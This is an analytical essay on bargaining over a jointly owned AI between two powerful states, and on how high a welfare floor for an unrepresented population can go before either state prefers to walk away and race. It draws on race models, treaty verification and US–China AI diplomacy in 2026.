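# Welfare floors for a shared AI and the powerful party's option to walk away

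## Shared AI, protected parties and the right to refuse

A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare that an agreement must secure for people who have no say in it. It matters for advanced AI because several powerful states or companies may decide to build one system together instead of one each. They would have to agree on the system's goals, which would affect the lives of many people outside the negotiation. A floor protects those people but requires the negotiators to give up some of what they want, and a negotiator who finds this too much to give up can refuse the deal and build an AI alone.

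Suppose two states, A and B, are considering a single jointly owned AI, though either could build its own. A third population, C, can't build one and has no vote on the project, although the AI will run much of the economy it lives in. A and B are principals, meaning they can bargain over the AI's objective and refuse the deal. C is a protected party, meaning the AI affects it, it has no bargaining power, and only a floor secures its welfare.

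Nobody has yet built such a system. The United States and China, the obvious candidates for A and B, agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on superintelligence, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agenda is modest. The two governments plan to share testing methods and open an alert channel for serious AI incidents, and they will keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Proposals for joint ownership go much further. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the research group Forethought drafts treaty text for an international project with a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation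 through which governments jointly owned a satellite communications network.

C also has partial counterparts among countries that depend on American or Chinese AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that this dependence exposes their economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Some of these countries might still become principals. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the two leaders, pool computing power, talent and data in a frontier project of their own, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. That figure overstates the bridge powers' strength, since it includes people who left long ago. But a group of countries that really could build a competitive system would, unlike C, have something to fall back on if it refused a deal, so the others would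 have to bargain with it.

### What each principal can get, with and without a deal

Economists describe a party's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the party values more. For simplicity, suppose each party's utility equals the units of resources it ends up with, out of the 100 that the shared AI can produce. This ignores attitudes to risk, though a cautious state may well prefer a certain 40 units to an even chance of 80 or nothing. Suppose also that six policies are available for the AI.

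| Policy of the shared AI | State A | State B | Population C | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 20 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 60 | 35 | 5 | nobody |
| 3 | 52 | 33 | 15 | nobody |
| 4 | 45 | 40 | 15 | nobody |
| 5 | 42 | 28 | 30 | nobody |
| 6 | 33 | 27 | 40 | A |
| No deal: A and B build separately | 40 | 25 | 5 | |

Setting C's column aside for now, the six policies make up the feasible set, the outcomes that A and B could bring about by agreeing. The bottom row shows their walk-away payoffs, what each expects to get if it refuses. These total only 70, because two states that build separately duplicate each other's work and hurry. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the textbook definition of a bargaining problem as a feasible set and a "disagreement point", the list of payoffs if the parties reach no agreement. Negotiators call the same quantity the BATNA, the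 best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

A principal signs only if the agreement gives it at least its walk-away payoff, a condition called its participation constraint. A needs 40 or more, so it refuses policy 6, and B needs 25 or more, so it refuses policy 1. Both accept policies 2 to 5. The test compares each principal's payoff only with that principal's own walk-away payoff, so nobody has to judge whether a unit of utility for A matters as much as a unit for B.

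Rules that look only at the quality of the outcome can select a policy that one party would reject. Policy 1 gives the two states 98 units between them, the largest joint total in the table, but B would still walk out. Baumann notes that maximising the sum of utilities sometimes violates "individual rationality", the usual textbook name for the participation constraint. Requiring Pareto optimality doesn't rule out policy 1 either. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy improves one principal's payoff without lowering another's, and every alternative to policy 1 would lower A's payoff. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper on the policies two parties might choose for a machine they own together, Critch (2017) acknowledges that a machine that served the first player and ignored the second would be Pareto optimal, though no second player would agree to it. Critch lists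 the missing walk-away payoffs first among the gaps for later work to fill.

Critch also assumes that the machine can choose a policy at random before it starts and then follow it throughout. The feasible set then includes any weighted average of the rows, in expectation. An even lottery between policies 1 and 4 is worth 61.5 to A and 30 to B, so B would accept it even though B would refuse policy 1 on its own.

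### Adding a floor for the third population

Now bring C's column back. Write $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$ for the three payoffs, $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the walk-away payoffs, $F$ for the feasible set and $f$ for the floor. The bargaining set is the set of agreements that respect the floor and both participation constraints:

$$\{(u_A,u_B,u_C)\in F:\; u_A\ge d_A,\; u_B\ge d_B,\; u_C\ge f\}.$$

C has a floor here instead of a walk-away payoff like those of A and B. The table shows that C would get 5 units if the talks failed, but C cannot make them fail, so that payoff doesn't limit anyone.

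Without a floor, C can expect to gain little. The best-known rule for choosing among acceptable agreements, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the one with the largest product of the principals' gains over walking away. In the table, that is policy 2, where A gains 20 and B gains 10. The shared AI produces 30 units more than the two separate ones, and all 30 go to the states. C receives 5, the same as it would have had with no agreement.

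A floor of 15 rules out policy 2 but leaves policies 3, 4 and 5 in the bargaining set, so the principals can still reach a deal. They may disagree about which policy to choose, since A does best under policy 3 and B under policy 4. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) treats this as an obstacle in its own right, because parties who would all gain from agreeing can still fail to agree if they hold different principles for choosing among the possible agreements.

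The floor also gives both states a lasting incentive to abandon it. Moving from policy 3 to policy 2 would give A 8 more units and B 2 more, all taken from C's share. If A and B counted only their own welfare, they would call this a Pareto improvement.

A floor of 40 for C makes agreement impossible. Only policy 6 gives C that much, and A refuses it because it offers A 33, while A can get 40 on its own. No other division of the AI's 100 units would help, because giving C 40 leaves 60 for the two states, which together insist on 65. Among the six policies, the highest floor that still permits an agreement is 30, under policy 5. If the AI could divide its units in any proportion, the limit would be 35.

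The floors in this example apply to whichever policy a lottery selects, because a floor that holds only on average is weak protection for people who get a single draw. For example, the even lottery between policies 1 and 4 gives C an average of 8.5, which is above a floor of 8, but C has a 50% chance of getting only 2.

### Why failure to agree points towards a race

The bottom row of the table is based on the assumption that states which cannot agree will build separate systems. This is Critch's reason for studying joint ownership. Critch expects the first AI systems more capable than people to play a pivotal part in directing civilisation. Institutions that understand the dangers then have a strong incentive to design such a system together, because a race leaves less time for safety, a premise Critch takes from earlier race models. But they will disagree about values, and no ethical principle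 is compelling enough to persuade everyone. If they disagree strongly enough about the machine's policy, each party does better with its own machine. Between states, that could mean an arms race in military AI.

Critch therefore concludes that unless joint ownership attracts the separate parties, the question of whose values the joint system ought to serve is "moot", since the system will never exist. This conclusion conflicts with much ethical writing on AI. Difficult bargaining also makes the parties more likely to give up on a joint system and fall back on their own projects.

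*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) repeats the argument in terms of bargaining versus racing and extends it to more ordinary products, such as an office assistant shared by a team or a security system shared by several companies. People will switch to the shared version only if they prefer it to individual control. Critch explained the mechanism most plainly in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. Nobody knows exactly how much the other side would get by walking away, so a plan that wastes value may offer them less than that, and they will then reject a deal that a better plan would have saved. For Critch, the main reason to care about Pareto optimality is that it makes people more likely to cooperate.

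Applied to C, the reasoning that favours efficient plans also counts against a floor, because a floor deliberately takes value from the principals and so raises the chance that one of them leaves.

Critch's paper, Critch and Russell's paper, and the later conference version, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), state the problem for principals only and set no floors. Adding C to their models as a third principal would not protect C either. The theorems extend to any number of parties, but they characterise Pareto-optimal policies by weights on the parties' interests, and a weight may be zero. In the interview with Filan, Critch hoped that the future would not lock in an arrangement that disenfranchised masses of people who had no say in what AI does. He suggested adding fairness as a constraint on the usual method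 of summing utilities, and a welfare floor is one such constraint. He said he had no theorem for the right balance between fairness and getting everyone to join.

The argument is also more of a motivation than a finding. The mathematics in these papers describes what an efficient joint policy looks like, but it does not show that failed talks produce a race or how bad the race would be. A great deal depends on how bad it would be. Critch and Russell write that under race conditions "everyone loses". Principals who believe this have low walk-away payoffs, which leave room for a generous floor. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees, calling a race to superintelligence self-defeating. So does *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which holds that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting one. *The Manhattan Trap* also describes the opposing view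 that a race is inevitable because the winner may gain a decisive military advantage. A government that holds this view and expects to win will demand a lot in return for signing an agreement.

### Refusing, cheating and building a rival

"Walking away" can mean three different things, and a floor fares differently under each.

A principal can refuse to sign. The others may then carry on without it, if they have the means, or the project may collapse. The participation constraint is a comparison between the proposed agreement and what the principal expects if it refuses.

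A principal can also sign and then cheat. Suppose A accepts policy 5, which is worth 42 to it, learns what it can from the joint project, and secretly trains a system from which it expects 50. Its participation constraint held when it signed. Critch and Russell touch on this risk when they discuss contracts under which the AI's priorities shift as events bear out one side's predictions. They write that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided that the principals stay willing to uphold them afterwards. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), which models binding agreements that parties can form and dissolve, notes that a rule allowing only all the signatories together to end an agreement assumes an outside enforcer who can hold an unwilling party to it. Where software agents handle the agreements, the paper takes it as the natural default that any signatory can leave,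 and the chances to do so come seconds apart instead of years. C has most to fear from cheating because it cannot retaliate when a signatory secretly stops honouring the floor.

A principal can also openly build a rival system, before or after signing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers American allies whom the United States shuts out of its own AI project. They could withhold their resources from it and put them into a joint project of their own, which might become competitive and would in any case slow the American one relative to China. Building a rival therefore deprives the original project of a member and also lowers the payoffs of those who remain, which makes the threat useful in bargaining. The same paper gives reasons to doubt that the threat would be credible, including the East Asian allies' dependence on the United States for their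 defence. A state with all the chips it needs may still be unable to risk a dispute with the country that defends it.

The bottom row of the table shows what A and B expect to get if they refuse the shared AI and build rivals. Given those numbers, both would accept a floor of 15 for C, but A would refuse a floor of 40. How high can a floor go before some principal prefers to build alone? And if C needs a floor above that limit, what, if anything, would persuade that principal to share the AI?

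## What a principal gets by walking away

The walk-away payoffs in the table, 40 units for A and 25 for B, were assumptions. A government working out its own figure would have to estimate its chance of winning the race that follows a refusal, the value of winning, the value of losing, and the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone. Write $q$ for the chance of catastrophe and $p$ for the chance of winning if there is none. If winning is worth $w$, losing $\ell$ and a catastrophe $k$, the walk-away payoff is

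$$d=(1-q)\,[\,p\,w+(1-p)\,\ell\,]+q\,k.$$

Here is one set of numbers that produces the table's bottom row. The race has a one-in-six chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 66 units, the loser gets 12, population C gets 6, and duplicated work wastes the remaining 16. A wins two races out of three, so A can expect 5/6 × (2/3 × 66 + 1/3 × 12) = 40 units, and B can expect 5/6 × (1/3 × 66 + 2/3 × 12) = 25.

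Modest changes in belief can change these payoffs a lot. State A refused policy 6, which gave C 40 units and A 33. If A thought a catastrophe was twice as likely, with a one in three chance, walking away would be worth only 32 to it and it would sign. Optimism would instead raise B's demand. If B, like A, believed it would win two races out of three, it too would demand 40, and the two states would together insist on 80 units instead of 65. They can't both be right, but rivals may well disagree in this way because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

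### When it pays to break an agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple version of this calculation to ask when two powers would keep an agreement that restricts AI. The guarantees in the title would come from a processor on each AI chip that could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, or block forbidden uses. In the model, each power either keeps the rules or secretly breaks them to get ahead. Once the other side discovers the breach, it drops the rules as well and an unrestricted race begins. Neither power has a reason to cheat if

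$$U(W)\times(1-P(\text{doom}))\times P(W\mid D)<1.$$

$U(W)$ is the value of winning the race, as a multiple of the agreement's value, which the model sets at 1. $P(\text{doom})$ is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in disaster for both sides, whether through loss of control over AI, war or catastrophic misuse. $P(W\mid D)$ is the probability that a power wins the race if it defects first. The left-hand side is the walk-away formula with defeat and catastrophe both worth zero.

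In the example, winning is worth 1.5 times the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. The agreement then holds if 1.35 × $P(W\mid D)$ < 1, so a power would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 0.74. Quick detection keeps that chance close to 0.5, because the other side can start racing almost at once. At 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.675, well below 1, so the agreement holds.

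Both inputs are rough estimates. The value of winning, 1.5, is a compromise between two kinds of state. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present holdings would value it at close to 1. The chance of catastrophe, 0.1, starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie go higher because that answer includes futures in which states coordinate, and because respondents probably left out lesser disasters such as a great-power war. The threshold is sensitive to the value of winning. At $U(W)=2$ it drops from 0.74 to 0.56, and the chance of catastrophe would have to rise to about a third to bring it back to 0.74.

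If the risk is high enough, no odds of winning justify a race. Since $P(W\mid D)$ can't exceed 1, the agreement is stable whenever $P(\text{doom})$ is greater than $1-1/U(W)$, which is one third when winning is worth 1.5. (The paper prints this cut-off as $1/U(W)$, or two thirds, but its own inequality gives the lower figure.)

A principal that openly refuses to sign, rather than signing and then cheating, gets no secret head start, though it may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie treat joining as another round of the same game with unequal starting positions, and say that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might sign, given plausible values. With the values in their main example, that leader wouldn't sign, since 1.35 × 0.8 is 1.08. It would have to put the risk of catastrophe at 17% or more, or get concessions from the laggard.

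If a welfare floor for C reduces the agreement's value to a principal by a tenth, the 1 on the right-hand side becomes 0.9 and the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.67.

The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they are, because it counts losing the race as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of zero, the threshold falls to 0.68, because a failed gamble no longer means losing everything. The model also treats any breach as the end of the agreement, although real breaches range from refusing a single inspection to operating a secret data centre.

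### Leaders and laggards

Aarne and Petrie's two powers are identical. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a frontrunner and a laggard, and they allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Each state chooses between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A pause puts safety first and slows development, but the contest goes on and one of the two still wins it. The choice depends on four variables:

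- the capability gap $\Delta$, the frontrunner's lead in such things as computing power, research and GDP, where 0 means parity;
- the winner's advantage $v$, between 0 and 1, so that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss $1-v$;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence $K$, measured against the value of a safe win and borne by both states;
- technological uncertainty $\sigma$, which makes a given lead less decisive.

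A state that wins by racing is assumed to have a 15% chance of losing control of its system, and a state that wins after pausing is assumed to have none. The 15% is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, though median forecasts of extinction are nearer 5%. Assuming zero risk after a pause probably makes pausing look safer than it is.

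If both states pause, the frontrunner wins with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. It prefers to go on pausing, provided that the laggard does too, if

$$K\;\ge\;\frac{v}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)(1-p)-1.$$

The laggard's condition is the same with $p$ in place of $1-p$. In each case this last factor is the state's chance of losing if both pause, and it appears because extra speed helps only in contests the state would otherwise have lost. A frontrunner would have lost few of these, so even a moderate fear of catastrophe is enough to make it pause, while a laggard would have lost most of them and will pause only if its fear is much greater.

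A second pair of thresholds applies when the rival is already racing. These are higher because a state that pauses in that case falls further behind. Together, the thresholds define four "worlds".

| World | Frontrunner | Laggard | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | pauses | pauses | Catastrophe is so costly that neither gains from speed |
| Trust | pauses if the laggard does | pauses if the frontrunner does | Both prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone |
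| Subversion | pauses | races | The frontrunner expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a small chance to overtake |
| Preemption | races | races | Each fears the other's head start more than catastrophe |

In a contest where the winner gets everything ($v=1$) and uncertainty is low ($\sigma=0.1$), two evenly matched states both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between there and about 8.9 times, they are in the Trust world, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Suppose instead that one state leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The frontrunner then pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The laggard would join a pause only if a catastrophe were more than 3.6 times as bad. This is the Subversion world, where a cautious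 leader can't stop the race by pausing.

Pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the first threshold at parity, from about 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make pausing harder. They also list the model's other simplifications: the states choose once, they agree on the cost of catastrophe, and the race stops as soon as one succeeds.

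Aarne and Petrie assume that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, which corresponds to $v=1$ and $K=0$ here. With those values, two evenly matched states race in this model but can keep the agreement in Aarne and Petrie's, because cooperation offers different things in each. A joint pause in this model leaves each state with an even chance of winning everything, while Aarne and Petrie's agreement guarantees each a value of 1. A shared AI resembles that agreement, because it gives a share to a state that might have lost.

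Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would be very harmful, which would move them towards the worlds where they gain by pausing. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These show concern, but none of them required a government to give up its position in the race, so they are weak evidence about what governments would sacrifice.

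### Cautious and bold principals

Two governments can agree on every probability and still value walking away very differently if their attitudes to risk differ. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with a race between the United States and China. The winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly all future resources. It gets 10,000 units, and the loser gets 1.

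The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a principal values as much as the gamble. With linear utility, where each unit is worth as much as the last, it is the average outcome, which at even odds is half of 10,001, or about 5,000. With logarithmic utility, every tenfold increase is worth the same, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, winning 10,000 units has a utility of 4 and losing, which leaves 1 unit, has a utility of 0. At even odds the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. If the probability of winning is $p$, the certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility is $10^{4p}$.

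| Chance of winning | Certainty equivalent, logarithmic utility | Certainty equivalent, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 2,001 |
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9,900 |

If the two sides have even odds of winning the race and a deal offers each 5,000 units, a logarithmic principal gets fifty times the least it would accept. A linear principal gets half a unit less than the gamble is worth on average, so it has no reason to sign. This example assumes that racing destroys nothing. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that left each side with 1 unit would lower the linear principal's figure to about 4,500. That would leave some room for a deal, though far less than risk aversion does.

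The most delicate number in Aarne and Petrie's condition also depends on the principal's attitude to risk. In the Forethought example, winning is worth twice as much as an even split to a principal with linear utility, but only 1.08 times as much to one with logarithmic utility. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the linear principal cheats if its chance of winning a race that ends safely is above 0.56. The logarithmic principal doesn't cheat even if it is certain to win such a race.

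So far, States A and B have valued every unit equally, like the linear principal. If A instead valued resources by their square root, a milder form of caution, its gamble would be worth a guaranteed 30 units instead of 40, and it would accept policy 6 after all.

Waiting can raise what principals demand. Suppose two powers with logarithmic utility and even odds postpone talks until the odds have moved to 70–30, with each equally likely to be ahead. The stronger will then demand about 631 units and the weaker about 16, so each side's expected demand rises from 100 to 323. Forethought concludes that delay shrinks the combined gains from a deal on average, and that the side ahead has the most reason to hold out.

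There is reason to expect principals to become bolder. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people satisfy ordinary self-interested wants fairly quickly, while some other wants keep growing with resources. After an economic explosion, decision-makers may be millions of times richer than today, so they will have satisfied the first kind of want and will spend nearly everything on the second. Those wants may be altruistic, but they may also be selfish, such as wanting to own more galaxies or to have more monuments than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead more people to adopt values that are linear in resources.

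If that is right, walk-away payoffs will move from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one, and there may be no one willing to sign later an agreement that cautious governments would sign now. But the argument concerns people who are already enormously rich. A government negotiating before the race has to consider its own survival, where most of the loss comes with the first units, so the logarithmic figures seem closer to the truth in its case.

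### Making refusal less attractive

Policy can act on each part of the payoff from walking away. Verification affects the odds of a secret breach. Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of inspection, including detailed testing of one in every thousand finished chips, which would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 tampered ones. Rules that the chips enforce themselves go further, but their failure would be more serious, because a state that found a way around them would get far ahead while its rivals' chips stayed locked.

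Verification alone does little about a principal that leaves openly. To address this, the chips could run on software that expires unless a group of approvers signs each update. If a state left, its data centres might then shut down or fall back to a restricted set of uses. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could withhold its signature to extract excessive concessions, and they doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research. They also mention that some people might welcome such a veto as a way to force a fairer distribution of benefits. If someone held one of the signing keys on behalf of population C, C would have the bargaining power it now lacks.

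Export controls on chips reduce a rival's chance of winning, but they don't necessarily make agreement easier, because the other side's chance rises by the same amount. Suppose controls raise A's chance of winning from two thirds to five sixths. B's walk-away payoff falls from 25 to 17.5, but A's rises from 40 to 47.5, so together they still demand 65. A now refuses policy 5, which gave C 30 units, and C can get at most 15 from the remaining policies. If the principals are cautious, a wider lead even increases their combined demands.

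Deterrence can lower the payoff for both sides. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking data centres. Forethought compares this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the superpowers limited their own defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. It also warns that the balance could be fragile, because a state might assemble the decisive technologies in secret. A powerful outsider could also threaten to sabotage a shared AI.

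Protections can also bind principals that leave. Suppose a rule took 15 of the winner's 66 units and gave them to C, whether or not the winner had joined the shared project. Walking away would then be worth about 32 units to A and 21 to B, and both would accept policy 6, which gives C 40. A floor that applies only inside the agreement discourages joining, and a rule that applies everywhere removes much of that disincentive. The rule could take the form of national law, a separate treaty, or limits built into the chips. It would be hard to enforce after the race, when the winner may be strong enough to ignore it. Forethought's remedies include AI systems that would hold a state to its own commitments, and a jointly built force controlled by AI systems that enforce the terms. Nobody has tried either, and governments may find them too strange to trust.

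### When a worse alternative is a threat

Telling B to sign or lose its chips is a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe extortion as a credible commitment to make the world worse in another party's view unless that party concedes something, and both sabotage and chip controls can fit that description. They worry that threats that get carried out could destroy much of the value that bargaining creates, even if only a small share of resources goes into them. Extortion also favours whoever is most willing to do harm, and nothing suggests that this party would care most about C.

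Such threats can also start wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recalls the argument, going back to Thucydides, that states fight when they fear a shift in power. A state that expects export controls to leave it weaker every year has a reason to act early. With sabotage, a government may enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack has compromised its forces. If it also fears that AI could help a rival locate its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it may be quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, even when the fear is unfounded. C would suffer in such a war despite having no part in the dispute.

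These dangers count most against measures that one side imposes on the other. Mutual inspections and limits on both sides' defences also make leaving less attractive, but each party accepts them in exchange for the other doing the same. A rule protecting C from whoever wins leaves neither state weaker relative to the other. It does lower both states' payoffs, so a state that rejected it might still call it coercion. Whether gains that depend on harming others should count at all in bargaining is a separate ethical question. It is prudent to start with the consensual measures, and sabotage looks like the worst basis for a lasting partnership.

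### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States is ahead of China in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, but it suggests that China would start an open race well behind.

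Falling costs partly offset the gap. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. A state that walked away with a copy of a shared model would therefore need fewer and fewer chips to use it. It wouldn't catch up at the frontier this way, because the leader gets the same savings. But cheaper AI does weaken inspections based on counting chips, and Aarne and Petrie concede that better algorithms could eventually make computations below a treaty's limits dangerous.

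Washington is still trying to widen its lead. It tightened controls on AI chips just before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

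The Shenzhen meeting was the first test of the dialogue that the two governments had announced in September. The governments had not agreed on its name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese State Council called it a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the new alert channel. According to The Straits Times, Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

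In November the two leaders nevertheless agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reported, and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment restricts which AI systems the two governments can build.

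Public statements give some idea of the values each side would use in the formula. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, which implies a winner's advantage close to 1. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which implies some fear of catastrophe but gives little indication of how large he thinks the winner's advantage is. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes both men, along with analysts who think that this mixture of shared danger and rivalry rules out substantial cooperation soon. The same article describes a precautionary slowdown at the American company Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. This situation, in which a leader slows down and worries about being overtaken, is close to Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world.

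If the Shenzhen commitments work, they will have the awkward side effect of making walking away more attractive. Keeping humans in charge of military decisions should make a race less likely to end in disaster. Suppose it halves the chance of catastrophe in the example, from one in six to one in twelve. Walking away is then worth 44 units to A and 27.5 to B. Population C's expected payoff from a race rises from 5 units to 5.5, but A now refuses policy 5, which would have given C 30.

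## How high a floor can go

A floor for C is affordable if enough is left to pay for it after A and B have each received what walking away is worth to them. Of the shared AI's 100 units, A needs 40 and B needs 25, which leaves 35. The same subtraction gives the highest feasible floor whenever the principals can divide resources as they like. Let $R$ be the total that an agreement makes available, $c_i$ the certainty equivalent of walking away for principal $i$, and $K(f)$ the cost of providing a floor $f$. An agreement exists if and only if

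$$\sum_i c_i+K(f)\le R.$$

A floor is feasible if it requires no more than the surplus, which is $R$ minus the sum of the principals' certainty equivalents. The principals can then fund the floor, take their certainty equivalents and share whatever remains. If the floor requires more than the surplus, at least one principal is left with less than its certainty equivalent and refuses. Forethought derives the condition for two powers without a floor, and the floor adds one more claim on $R$.

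A and B may give up more or less than C receives. If they must give up two units to deliver one, the 35 spare units support a floor of only 17.5. Admitting another principal also lowers the limit. A third state that could get 10 units alone and brings no new resources to the project would leave 25 units for C.

### When policies come as packages

Many decisions about an AI can't be divided like money. A rule about which weapons it may control, for instance, affects all three populations at once. The general test searches the whole feasible set $F$ for the outcome with the highest floor:

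$$\text{maximise } t\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\in F,\quad u_i\ge d_i\ \text{for each principal } i,\quad u_j\ge t\ \text{for each protected party } j.$$

The highest feasible floor is the largest $t$ that meets these conditions. It is 30 for the six policies in the table and 35 if the units can be divided freely. With two protected populations instead of one, the 35 units would have to cover both, so the limit would be 17.5 each.

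Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, uses a closely related program. Vazirani wanted an algorithm that could determine whether there is a deal all the bargainers would accept, which most game theory papers assume. The program sets a minimum for each party and maximises the amount by which all of them can exceed it. In the example, with a floor of 20 for C, the three minimums add up to 85, so each party can have 5 units more than its minimum. With a floor of 40, they add up to 105, and at least one party must fall short.

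This problem arose in mobile networks. As Vazirani recounts, 3G base stations shared out their capacity by a formula that sometimes left users with unacceptably slow connections, so engineers let each user set a minimum rate. One revised formula became unstable because it divided by each user's margin above the minimum, which could be close to zero or negative. Researchers at Lucent instead kept the old formula and added the minimums as constraints, but then it was hard to tell whether any allocation could meet every minimum.

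### Proving that a floor is impossible

Failing to find a policy that gives every party its minimum doesn't prove that none exists, and C's advocates could reasonably reply that A and B didn't look hard enough. A proof requires nonnegative weights, one for each party, that add up to one. It compares the weighted sum of the parties' minimums with the largest weighted sum of welfare that any feasible outcome reaches. If the largest sum is lower, no outcome can give everyone their minimum, since an outcome that did would have a weighted sum at least as high as that of the minimums.

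With a floor of 40 for C, the minimums are 40, 25 and 40. If each party has a weight of one third, the required weighted total is 35. Every way of dividing the AI's 100 units has a weighted total of 33.3, so the floor is impossible.

Equal weights don't always show that a set of floors is impossible to meet. Suppose again that delivering one unit to C uses up two units of resources, and that C's advocates ask for a floor of 20. With equal weights, the required total is 28.3, and the principals could reach 33.3 by giving everything to A, so the test doesn't rule the floors out. With weights of a quarter for A, a quarter for B and a half for C, the required total is 26.25, but no feasible outcome gets above 25, so the floors can't all be met. The right weights are proportional to the resources used to deliver one unit to each party, which is why C's is twice as high.

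Such weights exist for every impossible floor if the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every average of its members). Vazirani's algorithm relies on a version of this fact, and ends with either an agreement or a proof that there is none. But a short list of policies isn't convex. None of the six policies gives C 32 units on terms that both states accept, yet this can't be proved with any set of weights, because a lottery with a 16% chance of policy 1 and an 84% chance of policy 6 satisfies A and B and gives C about 34 units on average. C's advocates would hardly want that lottery, since it carries a 16% chance of leaving C with 2 units. If the principals can choose only from a list, they have to check each policy on it.

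Anyone can check a proof by weights with simple arithmetic, which makes it useful between parties that distrust each other. But the proof takes the walk-away payoffs as given, so a principal that exaggerates its walk-away payoff can appear to prove that an achievable floor is impossible.

### Cautious principals leave a lot of room

In Forethought's example of a race between the United States and China, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and both have logarithmic utility. The surplus is also the highest feasible floor for third parties, provided that each unit they receive takes one unit from the principals.

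| Odds of winning | Stronger side needs | Weaker side needs | Highest feasible floor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90–10 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95–5 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 37% |
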